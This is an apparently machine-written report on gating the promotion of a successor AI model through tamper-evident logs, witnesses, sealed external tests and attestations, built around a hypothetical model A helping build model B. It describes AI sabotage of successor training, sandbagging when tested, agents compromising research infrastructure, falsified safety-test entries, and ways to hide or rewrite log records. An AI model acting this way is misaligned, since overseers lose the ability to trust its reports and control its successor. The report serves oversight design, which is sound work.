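# Tamper-evident logs and independent tests on sealed tasks as conditions for promoting a successor AI model

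## What promoting a successor model means, and what a gate checks

Tamper-evident logs and sealed tests are two checks that a company, or an authority over it, could require before a new AI model replaces the one in use. The log records how the new model was made. It is built so that an inspector can detect later changes to the record, but it does not prevent them. In a sealed test, outsiders test the new model on tasks whose content neither the developer nor the model has seen. Both ideas apply outside AI too, but they matter for AI now because companies use their existing models for a growing share of the work of building new ones. The older model therefore helps make, and sometimes test, its own replacement.

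In this report, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. An agent is a model running with tools that let it write files, start programs and act on the results. The incumbent is the model now in use, and the successor is the candidate to replace it. Promotion means giving the successor a role, access or authority that it did not have before, inside or outside the company. A gate is a condition that the successor must meet before promotion, together with someone who has the power to refuse. A test is only a measurement, not a gate, if the company promotes the model whatever the score.

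Refusing to promote a model may set a developer back less than one would expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a rough parallel. In August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI had restricted Astra for security and had not refused to promote it, but a developer would presumably reassign computing after a refusal too. This also means that a gate on one model does little to slow the company as a whole.

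### Four kinds of promotion

During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and continues from the ones that look best. Keeping a checkpoint is the weakest form of promotion, because the copy gains only further training. A script may choose which checkpoints to keep by comparing scores, as in experiments with agents that rewrite their own code. These choices happen so often that outsiders could hardly examine each one, but a kept checkpoint's faults can pass to every model trained from it.

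Using a model inside the company is a larger step, because the model may then reach source code, computing clusters and confidential documents. It can therefore do harm before any customer uses it, or before the public knows it exists. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without the knowledge of the people in charge.

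A developer may also promote a model by giving it a part in building the next one. The model then writes training code, generates or filters training data, grades other models' answers, or drafts the tests. Its weights need not change. For example, a developer could let a model that summarises meetings for staff edit the next training run as well. This promotion differs from others because the model's mistakes can pass to later models. A bad summary misleads the people who read it, but a fault in training data enters the next model, which may then produce data for the one after.

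Public release exposes the most people, and some laws and company policies already address it. But if release is the only gate, the check can come very late. A developer can truthfully say it has not released a model while already using that model to develop its successor.

### How much of the building AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most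 of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Anthropic therefore produced the 26% figure itself and used Claude to measure Claude's own share of the work. The figure may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against.

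OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced human a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. An hour of running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. Over half of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range that an AI classifier judged successful needed at least one human intervention.

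OpenAI says people there still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But people can make the decision to promote a model while AI systems select nearly all the evidence for it. At Anthropic, Mint reports, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

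Both companies were reporting on themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on this subject as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A newer estimate comes from METR, an outside group whose researchers spent eleven weeks on internal data and staff interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Their best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. On benchmark scores alone, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The speed-up came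 from unreleased internal models.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and called that figure uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

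The difference between 26 percent and 80 percent doesn't mean the share tripled, because one figure is a share of a gain in speed and the other is a share of tasks. Someone deciding whether to promote a particular model would also want to know which parts of it its predecessor wrote, and neither figure shows this.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement, the far end of the trend, as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company says it has not reached that point. The problem for a gate starts well before then because, as Rodriguez observes, each faster round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

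### Models A and B

Suppose a developer's AI agents all run on model A. Supervised by thirty researchers, the agents built model B over twelve weeks. The agents wrote most of the training code, generated part of the training data and ran the experiments. Their final report lists 640 experiments, but the scheduler, which assigns jobs to the company's machines, started 643.

The final training run left 30 checkpoints. The developer scored all of them on its own suite of 500 programming and research tasks and kept the best, which is B. On that suite A solves 305 tasks, or 61 percent, and B solves 340, or 68 percent. The staff wrote 300 of the tasks and A wrote the other 200:

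| Author of the tasks | Tasks | A solves | B solves | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 | 175 | 186 | 11 |
| Model A | 200 | 130 | 154 | 24 |
| Total | 500 | 305 | 340 | 35 |

More than two thirds of B's lead comes from the two fifths of the suite that A wrote. This could be chance, B could really be better at tasks of that type, or it could have learned A's habits from data that A generated.

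The head of research wants model B to replace model A in the agents that will build model C. She wants this done within three weeks because a competitor is about to release a new model. She claims to the company's promotion board, which can refuse, that B is better than A at research engineering and no more likely than A to act outside its permissions. An outside evaluator holds 300 sealed tasks.

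### Who could spoil the decision

The head of research could mislead the board without lying. She chose the suite, can treat the three unlisted jobs as false starts, and has a deadline. Developers and outsiders do read the same evidence differently. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said it did not believe they had. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a report by Gizmodo, says that in its 10 November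 filing with the US securities regulator, the company treated its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research as reached. In the 2 November version, the company had warned only that it might be approaching that threshold. None of this proves bad faith, but it suggests that a developer's judgement of its own position can lag behind the evidence.

Model A is a party too, since it wrote training code for B and 200 of the tasks that B had to solve. A newsletter post, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describes how an AI system in such a position could deliberately sabotage alignment experiments (research meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend) or poison the training of later systems. A 2026 paper of the same title, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, includes incidents of AI subversion among the metrics it recommends that companies track. Deliberate sabotage is presumably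 rarer than mistakes that A makes in the code and then, for the same reason, misses in the tests. Access also matters, because agents that compromise research infrastructure may be able to reach records stored on the same machines. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which training ran.

B itself could spoil the result if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would, or if it deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. Training that rewarded good conduct only in test-like settings might be enough to cause this, even if B has nothing like a plan.

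The evaluator can also fail. A careless one lets the sealed tasks leak, or gives B better tools than A and credits the difference to B. A captured one is lenient because it depends on the developer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's text, though METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR still reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, so its dependence on the company did not lead to a favourable verdict in that case.

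### What each check is for

The log records how B was made. If it is complete, the promotion board can find the three missing jobs in it and learn whether they were false starts or failed safety tests. The board can also see which training data A generated, who approved that data, and whether the file on the evaluator's machine is the one the training run produced. Even a faultless log doesn't show whether B is a good model.

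The sealed test measures what B does. The evaluator runs A and B on the same 300 tasks to check whether B's lead of seven percentage points holds. A did not write these tasks, and nobody used them to pick the best of 30 checkpoints. Because the test measures only behavior, the score does not depend on who wrote B's code, and the test can miss a fault that appears only under a rare condition absent from all 300 tasks. In that case, the log might give an investigator a place to start by showing that A wrote a certain batch of data and that no person read it.

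The methods used in the gate are older than the problem of promoting successor models. Tamper-evident records come from computer security, testing on data not used to fit a model comes from statistics, and the rule that someone other than the author examines the accounts comes from auditing. The log has to be running before the agents' first experiment, because a record assembled in week twelve can contain only what the agents and staff then choose to report. The sealed tasks can come later, since the evaluator can prepare them during training and run them in the final three weeks.

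## How a tamper-evident log works

Laboratory notebooks solve a similar problem on paper. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) describe how a researcher who may need to prove the date of an idea writes dated entries in a book with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank. A notary or a manager signs the book regularly, and removing a page damages the binding. A digital file has no binding, so a person with access can change it without leaving a mark on the disk. Haber and Stornetta therefore looked for a way to protect the data itself, whatever medium holds it.

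### Hashes and chains

Haber and Stornetta's main tool was the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes, whether the file is one line of text or a terabyte of model weights. Haber and Stornetta require that the function be easy to compute and that nobody be able, in practice, to find two different files with the same hash. Someone who keeps the hash can later check whether a file is still the same, and the developer can give out the hash without giving out the file. If an entry can only read "passed" or "failed", however, an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches, so the developer should add a random string to the entry before hashing it.

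A list of separate hashes protects each file but not the list, because someone could drop a file and its hash together. A hash chain closes this gap. Each link is the hash of the previous link combined with the new entry:

c1 = H(entry 1), c2 = H(c1, entry 2), c3 = H(c2, entry 3), and so on.

If someone edits entry 5 in a chain of eight, c5, c6, c7 and c8 all change. An inspector who kept only the original c8 will notice. Removing entry 5, or swapping it with entry 6, has the same effect.

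Haber and Stornetta used linked hashes to design a time-stamping service that its customers did not have to trust. Each certificate contained the customer's hash, the time, a sequence number and information from the previous certificate. The service could not back-date a document, because it had already issued the later certificates without any information from that document. It could not post-date one either, because the certificate needed information from requests that had not yet arrived. The service could still cheat only by preparing a fake chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before checking all of it.

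Publishing a link from time to time, for example in a newspaper, makes that fraud much harder because a fake chain would have to match every printed copy. A company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in red in the New York Times.

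A hash function can also become insecure over time if someone learns how to find two files with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta propose time-stamping the old certificates again under a new function before the old one breaks. Somebody has to remember to do this for records that an investigator may open ten years after a model's release.

### Eight entries from the making of model B

Chains are slow to check, because verifying an old entry against the latest link requires a hash for every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that in a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event was in the chain would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their own log needed about 3 kilobytes for the same proof. It used a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs,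 and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

Suppose the log of model B's development held only eight entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Project starts; hash of model A's weights |
| 2 | First version of the training code |
| 3 | Batch of training data written by model A |
| 4 | Staff approval of that batch |
| 5 | Safety test of a trial version: 14 of 200 runs went outside permissions |
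| 6 | Change to the training code |
| 7 | Start of the final training run |
| 8 | Hash of the checkpoint chosen as model B |

In the tree below, h5 is the hash of entry 5, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and so on upwards.

```
                       root
                /                \
           h1234                  h5678
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
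      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The outside evaluator already holds the root and wants to know whether entry 5 is in the log. The log's keeper, here a team at the developer, sends entry 5 and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The evaluator hashes entry 5 to get h5, combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, the evaluator has confirmed that the entry is in the log at position 5, without seeing the other seven entries.

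Now suppose someone changes "14 of 200" to "4 of 200". This changes h5, and therefore h56, h5678 and the root. The tree's other 11 hashes stay the same, including the three that the keeper sent, but combining those three with the edited entry produces a different root from the one the evaluator holds. To hide the edit, the keeper would have to find a false text with the same hash as the true one, which the hash function makes infeasible.

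Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof has 10 hashes for a log of 1,024 entries, 20 for about a million, and 30 for about a billion (2 to the power of 30). At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes are 960 bytes.

### Signed roots and the two proofs

The keeper signs the current root and publishes it at regular intervals. Only the holder of a private key can make a digital signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so the keeper cannot later deny having issued the root. Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar scheme for companies, in which a company would hash every document created in a day, collect the hashes in a daily log, and time-stamp only the log. If model B's developer published a root every hour for twelve weeks, the resulting 2,016 signed roots would fit easily into a megabyte.

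An auditor asks the keeper for two kinds of proof, which Crosby and Wallach call membership and incremental proofs. The more common names, inclusion and consistency proofs, come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The exchange about entry 5 was an inclusion proof. It ties an entry to one root, but on its own it doesn't show whether today's log extends yesterday's or replaces it.

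A consistency proof shows that the earlier entries in a log have not changed. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday, and the evaluator kept Monday's root, which is the hash of h1234 and h56. The keeper sends h1234, h56 and h78. The evaluator recomputes Monday's root from the first two and Tuesday's root from all three. If both results match the roots, the first six entries must be the same on both days, because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56. If someone had edited entry 5 overnight, no value of h56 would fit both roots. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an upper limit for the length of such a proof, which is 31 hashes for a log of about a billion entries.

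Somebody has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach designed their log for a completely untrustworthy keeper, but it still needs at least one honest auditor. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a given root, it can tamper with the entries under that root without risk of being caught. Auditors may check a random sample of roots, which will sooner or later catch a keeper that tampers regularly. But a developer with one failed safety test to hide may need to tamper only once, and a sample could miss that. Checking all 2,016 roots takes almost no effort, so the evaluator has little reason to check only a sample.

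The promotion board will also want to search the log without reading all of it, and Crosby and Wallach describe an extension that allows this. Whoever writes an entry can flag it, for instance as a failed safety test. Each node higher up the tree carries the flag if anything below it does, and the hashes cover the flags. When the board asks for all flagged entries, the keeper has to supply them, along with a proof that the branches it left out contain none. This works only if the writer set the flag correctly, and a writer who wants to hide an entry from the board has a reason to leave it off.

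### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs compare the log with a root that the auditor already holds, so a keeper can deceive auditors by maintaining two logs. For example, entry 5 could read 14 of 200 in the log shown to the company's safety team and 4 of 200 in the log shown to the outside evaluator. Each log has its own signed roots and passes every inclusion and consistency check. This is called a split view, and neither reader can discover it alone.

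If the keeper shows two readers different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for a log of eight entries prove misconduct, and a third party can verify this without trusting either reader. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the readers can demand a consistency proof linking the two roots, which the keeper cannot produce.

The two versions of the Certificate Transparency specification differ on how much reassurance this provides. In the 2013 version, Laurie and colleagues wrote that comparing roots and consistency proofs would efficiently detect a log that showed different things to different people, so nobody had to trust logs blindly. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, concedes that a misbehaving log can evade auditing by showing different things to different people. It concludes that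 users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and it leaves remedies to other documents. The mathematics did not change between the versions. Comparing roots does expose a split view, but neither the proofs nor the signatures ensure that anyone compares the roots.

A witness is an outsider who keeps the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof when a new one arrives, and signs the new root only if the proof holds. The promotion board accepts only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If there are three witnesses and the board requires two signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, because it can sign both versions of the log while the two honest witnesses each sign a different one. If the board requires all three signatures, a split view needs all three witnesses to be dishonest, but a single offline witness can prevent the board from accepting new roots.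 With n witnesses and k required signatures, where k is more than half of n, a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

Witnesses see only hashes, so a regulator or even a competitor could serve as one and learn little beyond how fast the log grows. This matters for a developer that treats its training code as a trade secret. Web certificates may also be moving toward the use of witnesses. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for certificates with public logging built in, in which other parties check the issuer's log and add their signatures to the issuer's own.

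### Keys that protect only the past

An honest keeper can still lose control of the machine that writes the log to an intruder, which could be an AI agent like those that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026. Published roots protect older entries, but not those added since the last root. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to protect entries made before a takeover that takes little computation. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

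The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses this key to compute a tag for the first entry that nobody without the key could produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one, erases the old one, and repeats this after every entry. Keys replaced in this way are called forward-secure. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds the key for entry 6, but cannot reverse the hash to recover the keys for entries 1 to 5. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the later ones and check every tag.

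The intruder can delete old entries, or the whole file, but cannot forge convincing replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the loss at the next contact. After the takeover, the intruder can make the logging machine write anything, with valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect those later entries. If agents took over model B's logging machine at the start of week seven, the record of the first six weeks would still be reliable, but later entries would be of little use as evidence.

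Cryptography cannot stop someone from deleting log entries. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey point to hardware that can write but not erase, or to a paper printout. They also note that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection could simply send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. Such connections are normal inside an AI company, so forward-secure keys are probably most useful there as a backup for the minutes when a connection has failed or somebody has cut it.

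The scheme is also weak when the company itself is under suspicion, because whoever holds the first key can compute all the others and forge the entire log. Crosby and Wallach point out that forward-secure schemes assume the keeper is honest until something goes wrong, whereas their own design never trusts the keeper. For a promotion gate, forward-secure keys therefore mainly help a developer against its own agents, and outsiders who doubt the developer need witnesses.

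### The record of Certificate Transparency

The best evidence that such logs catch real mistakes comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. A single bad authority can therefore endanger everyone whose software trusts it. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack motivated the introduction of Certificate Transparency.

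On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate, the preliminary form of a certificate, for google.com without a request from Google. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found it in the public logs and, with Symantec, traced it to an internal test. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google soon found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec then audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

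Symantec may well have reported everything it knew the first time. That makes the case more relevant to model B and its three unlisted experiments, because a developer can give an incomplete account in good faith and an outsider with the log can still find what is missing. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Until then, Chrome had required logging only for certificates with the most thorough identity checks.

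In a more recent and less encouraging case, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public look-up service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed these for more than eighteen months, partly because its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. After mishandling two private warnings, it began to act on 3 September 2025, the day of a public report by Zhang (2025), *Incident Report*. Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Many browsers reject certificates that are not in at least two logs, but most look-up software does not check for this, so the certificates would have worked with that software even if Fina had not logged them.

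A promotion board can copy the browsers' rule by refusing any model whose development is not in the log. It will be harder to copy Google's other advantage in 2015, which was that Google knew which certificates it had ordered and could spot one it hadn't. Nobody outside model B's developer knows which experiments should be in the log, so a missing or false entry would not stand out to an outsider.

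### What "tamper-evident" leaves out

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. Nobody can change a tamper-proof record, but Crosby and Wallach consider such a record impractical while it sits on a dishonest keeper's machine. In an append-only record, people may add entries but never alter or remove them. File permissions can enforce this rule until an administrator lifts them, whereas a consistency proof lets an outsider check whether the keeper has followed it. Encryption hides what an entry contains but does not stop a keeper from deleting it, and a log that everyone can read may still be tamper-evident. Hashes cannot show whether an entry is true, because that depends on what happened in the laboratory.

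A keeper can delete an entry without detection if it does so before publishing the next root. Suppose an agent logs the failed safety test at 10:20, the keeper deletes the entry at 10:40, and the next root comes out at 11:00. That root covers a log without the test, and it will pass every later check. Certificate Transparency, as specified by Laurie and colleagues, reduces this risk by requiring a log to return a signed timestamp immediately for each certificate it accepts. This receipt is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Anyone who holds it can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the keeper cannot supply one, the receipt proves that the keeper broke its promise. Crosby and Wallach shorten the gap by having the log issue a new commitment after every entry. Neither method helps if the agent and the keeper both want the entry gone, or if nobody sent it to the log.

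A false entry is even harder to detect. Suppose model A runs the safety test, sees 14 violations and logs 4. If nobody changes the entry afterwards, every proof about it will succeed for as long as the log exists. For documents whose date doesn't matter in itself, Haber and Stornetta claimed a benefit from timestamping only when the knowledge or motive needed to falsify them appears long after they were written. A company that timestamps its routine documents every day can't know which of them will later look incriminating, but anyone who wants B promoted knows immediately what a failed safety test means. The log still preserves the false entry as evidence. If another machine logged a hash of the raw transcripts of those 200 runs, an investigator can compare the transcripts with the entry, and whoever wrote the false entry can no longer make them agree.

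Finally, suppose there are no witnesses and the keeper throws away the whole log in week twelve. It writes a new one in which the three missing experiments never ran, invents plausible times, recomputes the hashes and signs 2,016 new roots. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so rebuilding a log of 100,000 entries would take about a minute. If nobody else kept an earlier root, the new log will pass every check the real one would have passed. If the evaluator had saved just the root from the end of week three, the keeper could not alter anything before that point undetected, though it could still rewrite the nine weeks that followed.

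## Whether the record is complete and belongs to the model being promoted

Suppose the keeper of model B's log enters 320 of the 643 experiments and leaves out the rest. Every inclusion and consistency proof still succeeds, because the proofs cover only the entries that somebody made. The log is tamper-evident but incomplete. A log is complete if it contains everything it was meant to record, and cryptography cannot guarantee that. Completeness also depends on a written list of what the log should record, which the developer and the promotion board agree on before the first experiment. Without that list, the developer can later claim that an awkward run was never in scope.

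For a decision on model B, the list would look roughly like this:

| What the log should hold | Who or what writes the entry | Where an omission might show |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the training data | The program that loads the data | Access records of the storage system |
| Versions of the training code | The version-control system | The code in the running job |
| Computing used | The scheduler | Measurements of network traffic or power |
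| Agents' actions | The software that runs the agents | Network records |
| Edits to tests and harness | The version-control system | A comparison of the test files before and after |
| Every evaluation run, including discarded ones | The harness | The scheduler's list of jobs |
| Approvals | The person who approves, with their own key | The person's own copy |
| Hash of the final weights | The training job | A hash that the evaluator computes |

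An omission is easiest to find when someone else holds a record of the same event. The board knows about model B's three unlisted experiments only because the scheduler keeps a separate list. If model A's agents could also edit that list, they could hide the omission. Discarded evaluation runs are especially easy to leave out, because a developer can run a safety test whose results vary five times and file only the best result without making a false entry.

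### Capture outside the developer's software

An outsider could capture the machines' traffic instead of relying on the developer's entries. Cankaya sketches such a system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper is a working draft intended for treaties between rival states, and no one has built the complete system.

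A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on each link between a group of AI servers and the outside. It hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting any of it. The hashes go to the outside verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it exactly. The developer also writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of traffic was, such as a file download or the answer to a user's request.

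Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching traffic into a closed set of computers inside its own facility, which check it against the hashes and the manifest. These computers then re-run the claimed computation and compare the result with the one the developer claimed. The machine doing the heavy calculation never receives the claimed result, so it cannot copy it. Only a short verdict leaves the building. If the developer cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different result, the manifest may be false or the equipment faulty, and the two sides have to investigate.

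Random checks are much better at finding long secret jobs than short ones. Suppose the evaluator challenges 100 of the 2,016 hours in which the agents built model B. A hidden one-week training run fills 168 of those hours, so the evaluator is almost certain to challenge at least one of them. A hidden two-hour safety test would go undetected about nine times in ten. Cankaya relies on deterrence, which works when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. For the two-hour test, the developer's loss from being caught would have to be more than ten times what it gains by hiding the result.

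Accounting for all of the developer's computing has the same weakness. A developer with 1,000 AI chips has 2,016,000 chip-hours over twelve weeks. Suppose logged jobs account for 1,900,000 of these and idle time for another 100,000. The remaining 16,000 would be enough for a small unlogged training run, and the board should ask about them. But a safety test of 200 short runs might take only 50 chip-hours, which rounding could hide. The total also leaves out any machines the developer rents elsewhere without telling the evaluator.

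Someone has to check any claim that a machine is idle. An inspector can fill the machine's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces under a time limit. If that memory were secretly in use for other work, the machine would have to fetch the pieces from somewhere else. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, whereas a request to another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing.

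Taps suit finished models better than training runs. When a model only answers requests, a few hundred chips can form a closed group with little traffic in or out. For a training run, the taps might have to surround the whole cluster or monitor the much faster links between its chips, which probably means sampling that traffic.

A promotion gate could probably work with less than this, because a company and its evaluator are not rival states. Much of the equipment already exists. Cankaya mentions Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and time-stamp its exchange's traffic. An AI developer could store its traffic with similar equipment and send the hashes to its evaluator, without the closed computers or the guards. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to install the taps properly, but agents that had taken over the servers could not erase traffic the taps had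 already captured.

### From the log to the weights

Even a complete log may describe a different model. The developer could present checkpoint 22 to the board with the records of checkpoint 17, by mistake or because checkpoint 17 had the better safety results. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that would catch this. The gate is designed mainly for companies that download models and software from others, where "promotion" means admitting a file to a trusted environment, but the same steps would work for a model that a company trained itself.

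The gate depends on attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made. For model B, the training job would record its data, code, software libraries, settings and random seeds, the type of machine, the start and end times, and the hash of the resulting weights. The signature covers the whole statement, including the hash, so nobody can attach the statement to another file. Separate claims cover release, including the file format, security scan results and the permissions the model needs.

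When someone presents B for promotion, the gate first checks the file format, because some formats let hidden code run when a program loads the weights. It then verifies the signatures and compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the file. If the file is really checkpoint 22 with checkpoint 17's attestation, the check fails. Next, the gate scans the accompanying software for known dangers. A company that has the tools can also load the file in isolation and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as attempts to contact outside machines. The gate then allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it until someone supplies the missing evidence, and records the decision in every case.

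Tan and colleagues have published the design and a plan for evaluating it, but no results. They concede that scans cannot reliably find a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

A statement with a valid signature can still be false. If model A's agents control the training job, they can have it sign a list that leaves out one batch of data. An auditor could test the statement by repeating the training from one saved checkpoint to the next, using the logged data and code, and checking whether the result matches the second checkpoint. Cankaya lists replaying training steps among the tasks for the closed computers. If the 30 checkpoints of model B's final run are equally spaced, repeating three intervals takes a tenth of the run's compute and catches a single false interval one time in ten.

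The auditor also needs the repeated calculation to give the same numbers. Different chips can add the same figures in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences can grow over many steps. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of operations and so gets identical results when a language model runs on different types of Nvidia chip.

### From the tested model to the model in use

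The evaluator tests B on one machine, and the agents that build model C will run on thousands of others. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word that the same model runs on all of them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar problem in public funding, where applicants want to know whether the agency used the AI model and scoring rules it announced.

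Bicakci's answer uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory even the operator cannot read. When it starts, the processor hashes the software, the weights, the scoring rules and the prompt, and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A verifier supplies a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier then compares the hashes with the approved ones the agency published earlier.

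For each evaluation, the system produces a signed record that Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle. It contains the hash of the applicant's file, the hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received, the measurement of the model and rules, the time, and the model's answer. Anyone who has the bundle, the approved list and the manufacturer's certificates can check that the approved model ran on the right file and that nobody changed the answer afterwards. Bicakci builds on earlier work on attestable audits, which run AI safety tests inside such hardware so that outsiders can verify which tests were run on which model.

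For model B, a sealed task would replace the grant application. The bundle would tie B's answer to the task, the weights and the harness. The promotion board could then require reports with the same weights hash from the machines that run B after promotion. Each report covers one machine at one start, so the board would need a report from every machine each time it starts.

The match can also fail for innocent reasons. If the developer compresses B's weights to make the model cheaper to run, the file's hash changes, and the board has to decide whether the compressed version needs its own test. The weights can also match even though the tested system differs from the one in use. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests in 2026 without the classifiers and monitoring it adds to its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models themselves could do. A board that reads such a score should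 know that the system in use will have different prompts, tools and safeguards, and the approved list should name them.

Bicakci says the bundle does not show that the model judged well or that the scoring rules were fair, and that it is only as reliable as the manufacturer's keys and the chip's defences. An agency that keeps its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent keeper. An AI developer that keeps its own list has the same conflict, because it could quietly add a second version of B.

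### Agents that edit their own harness

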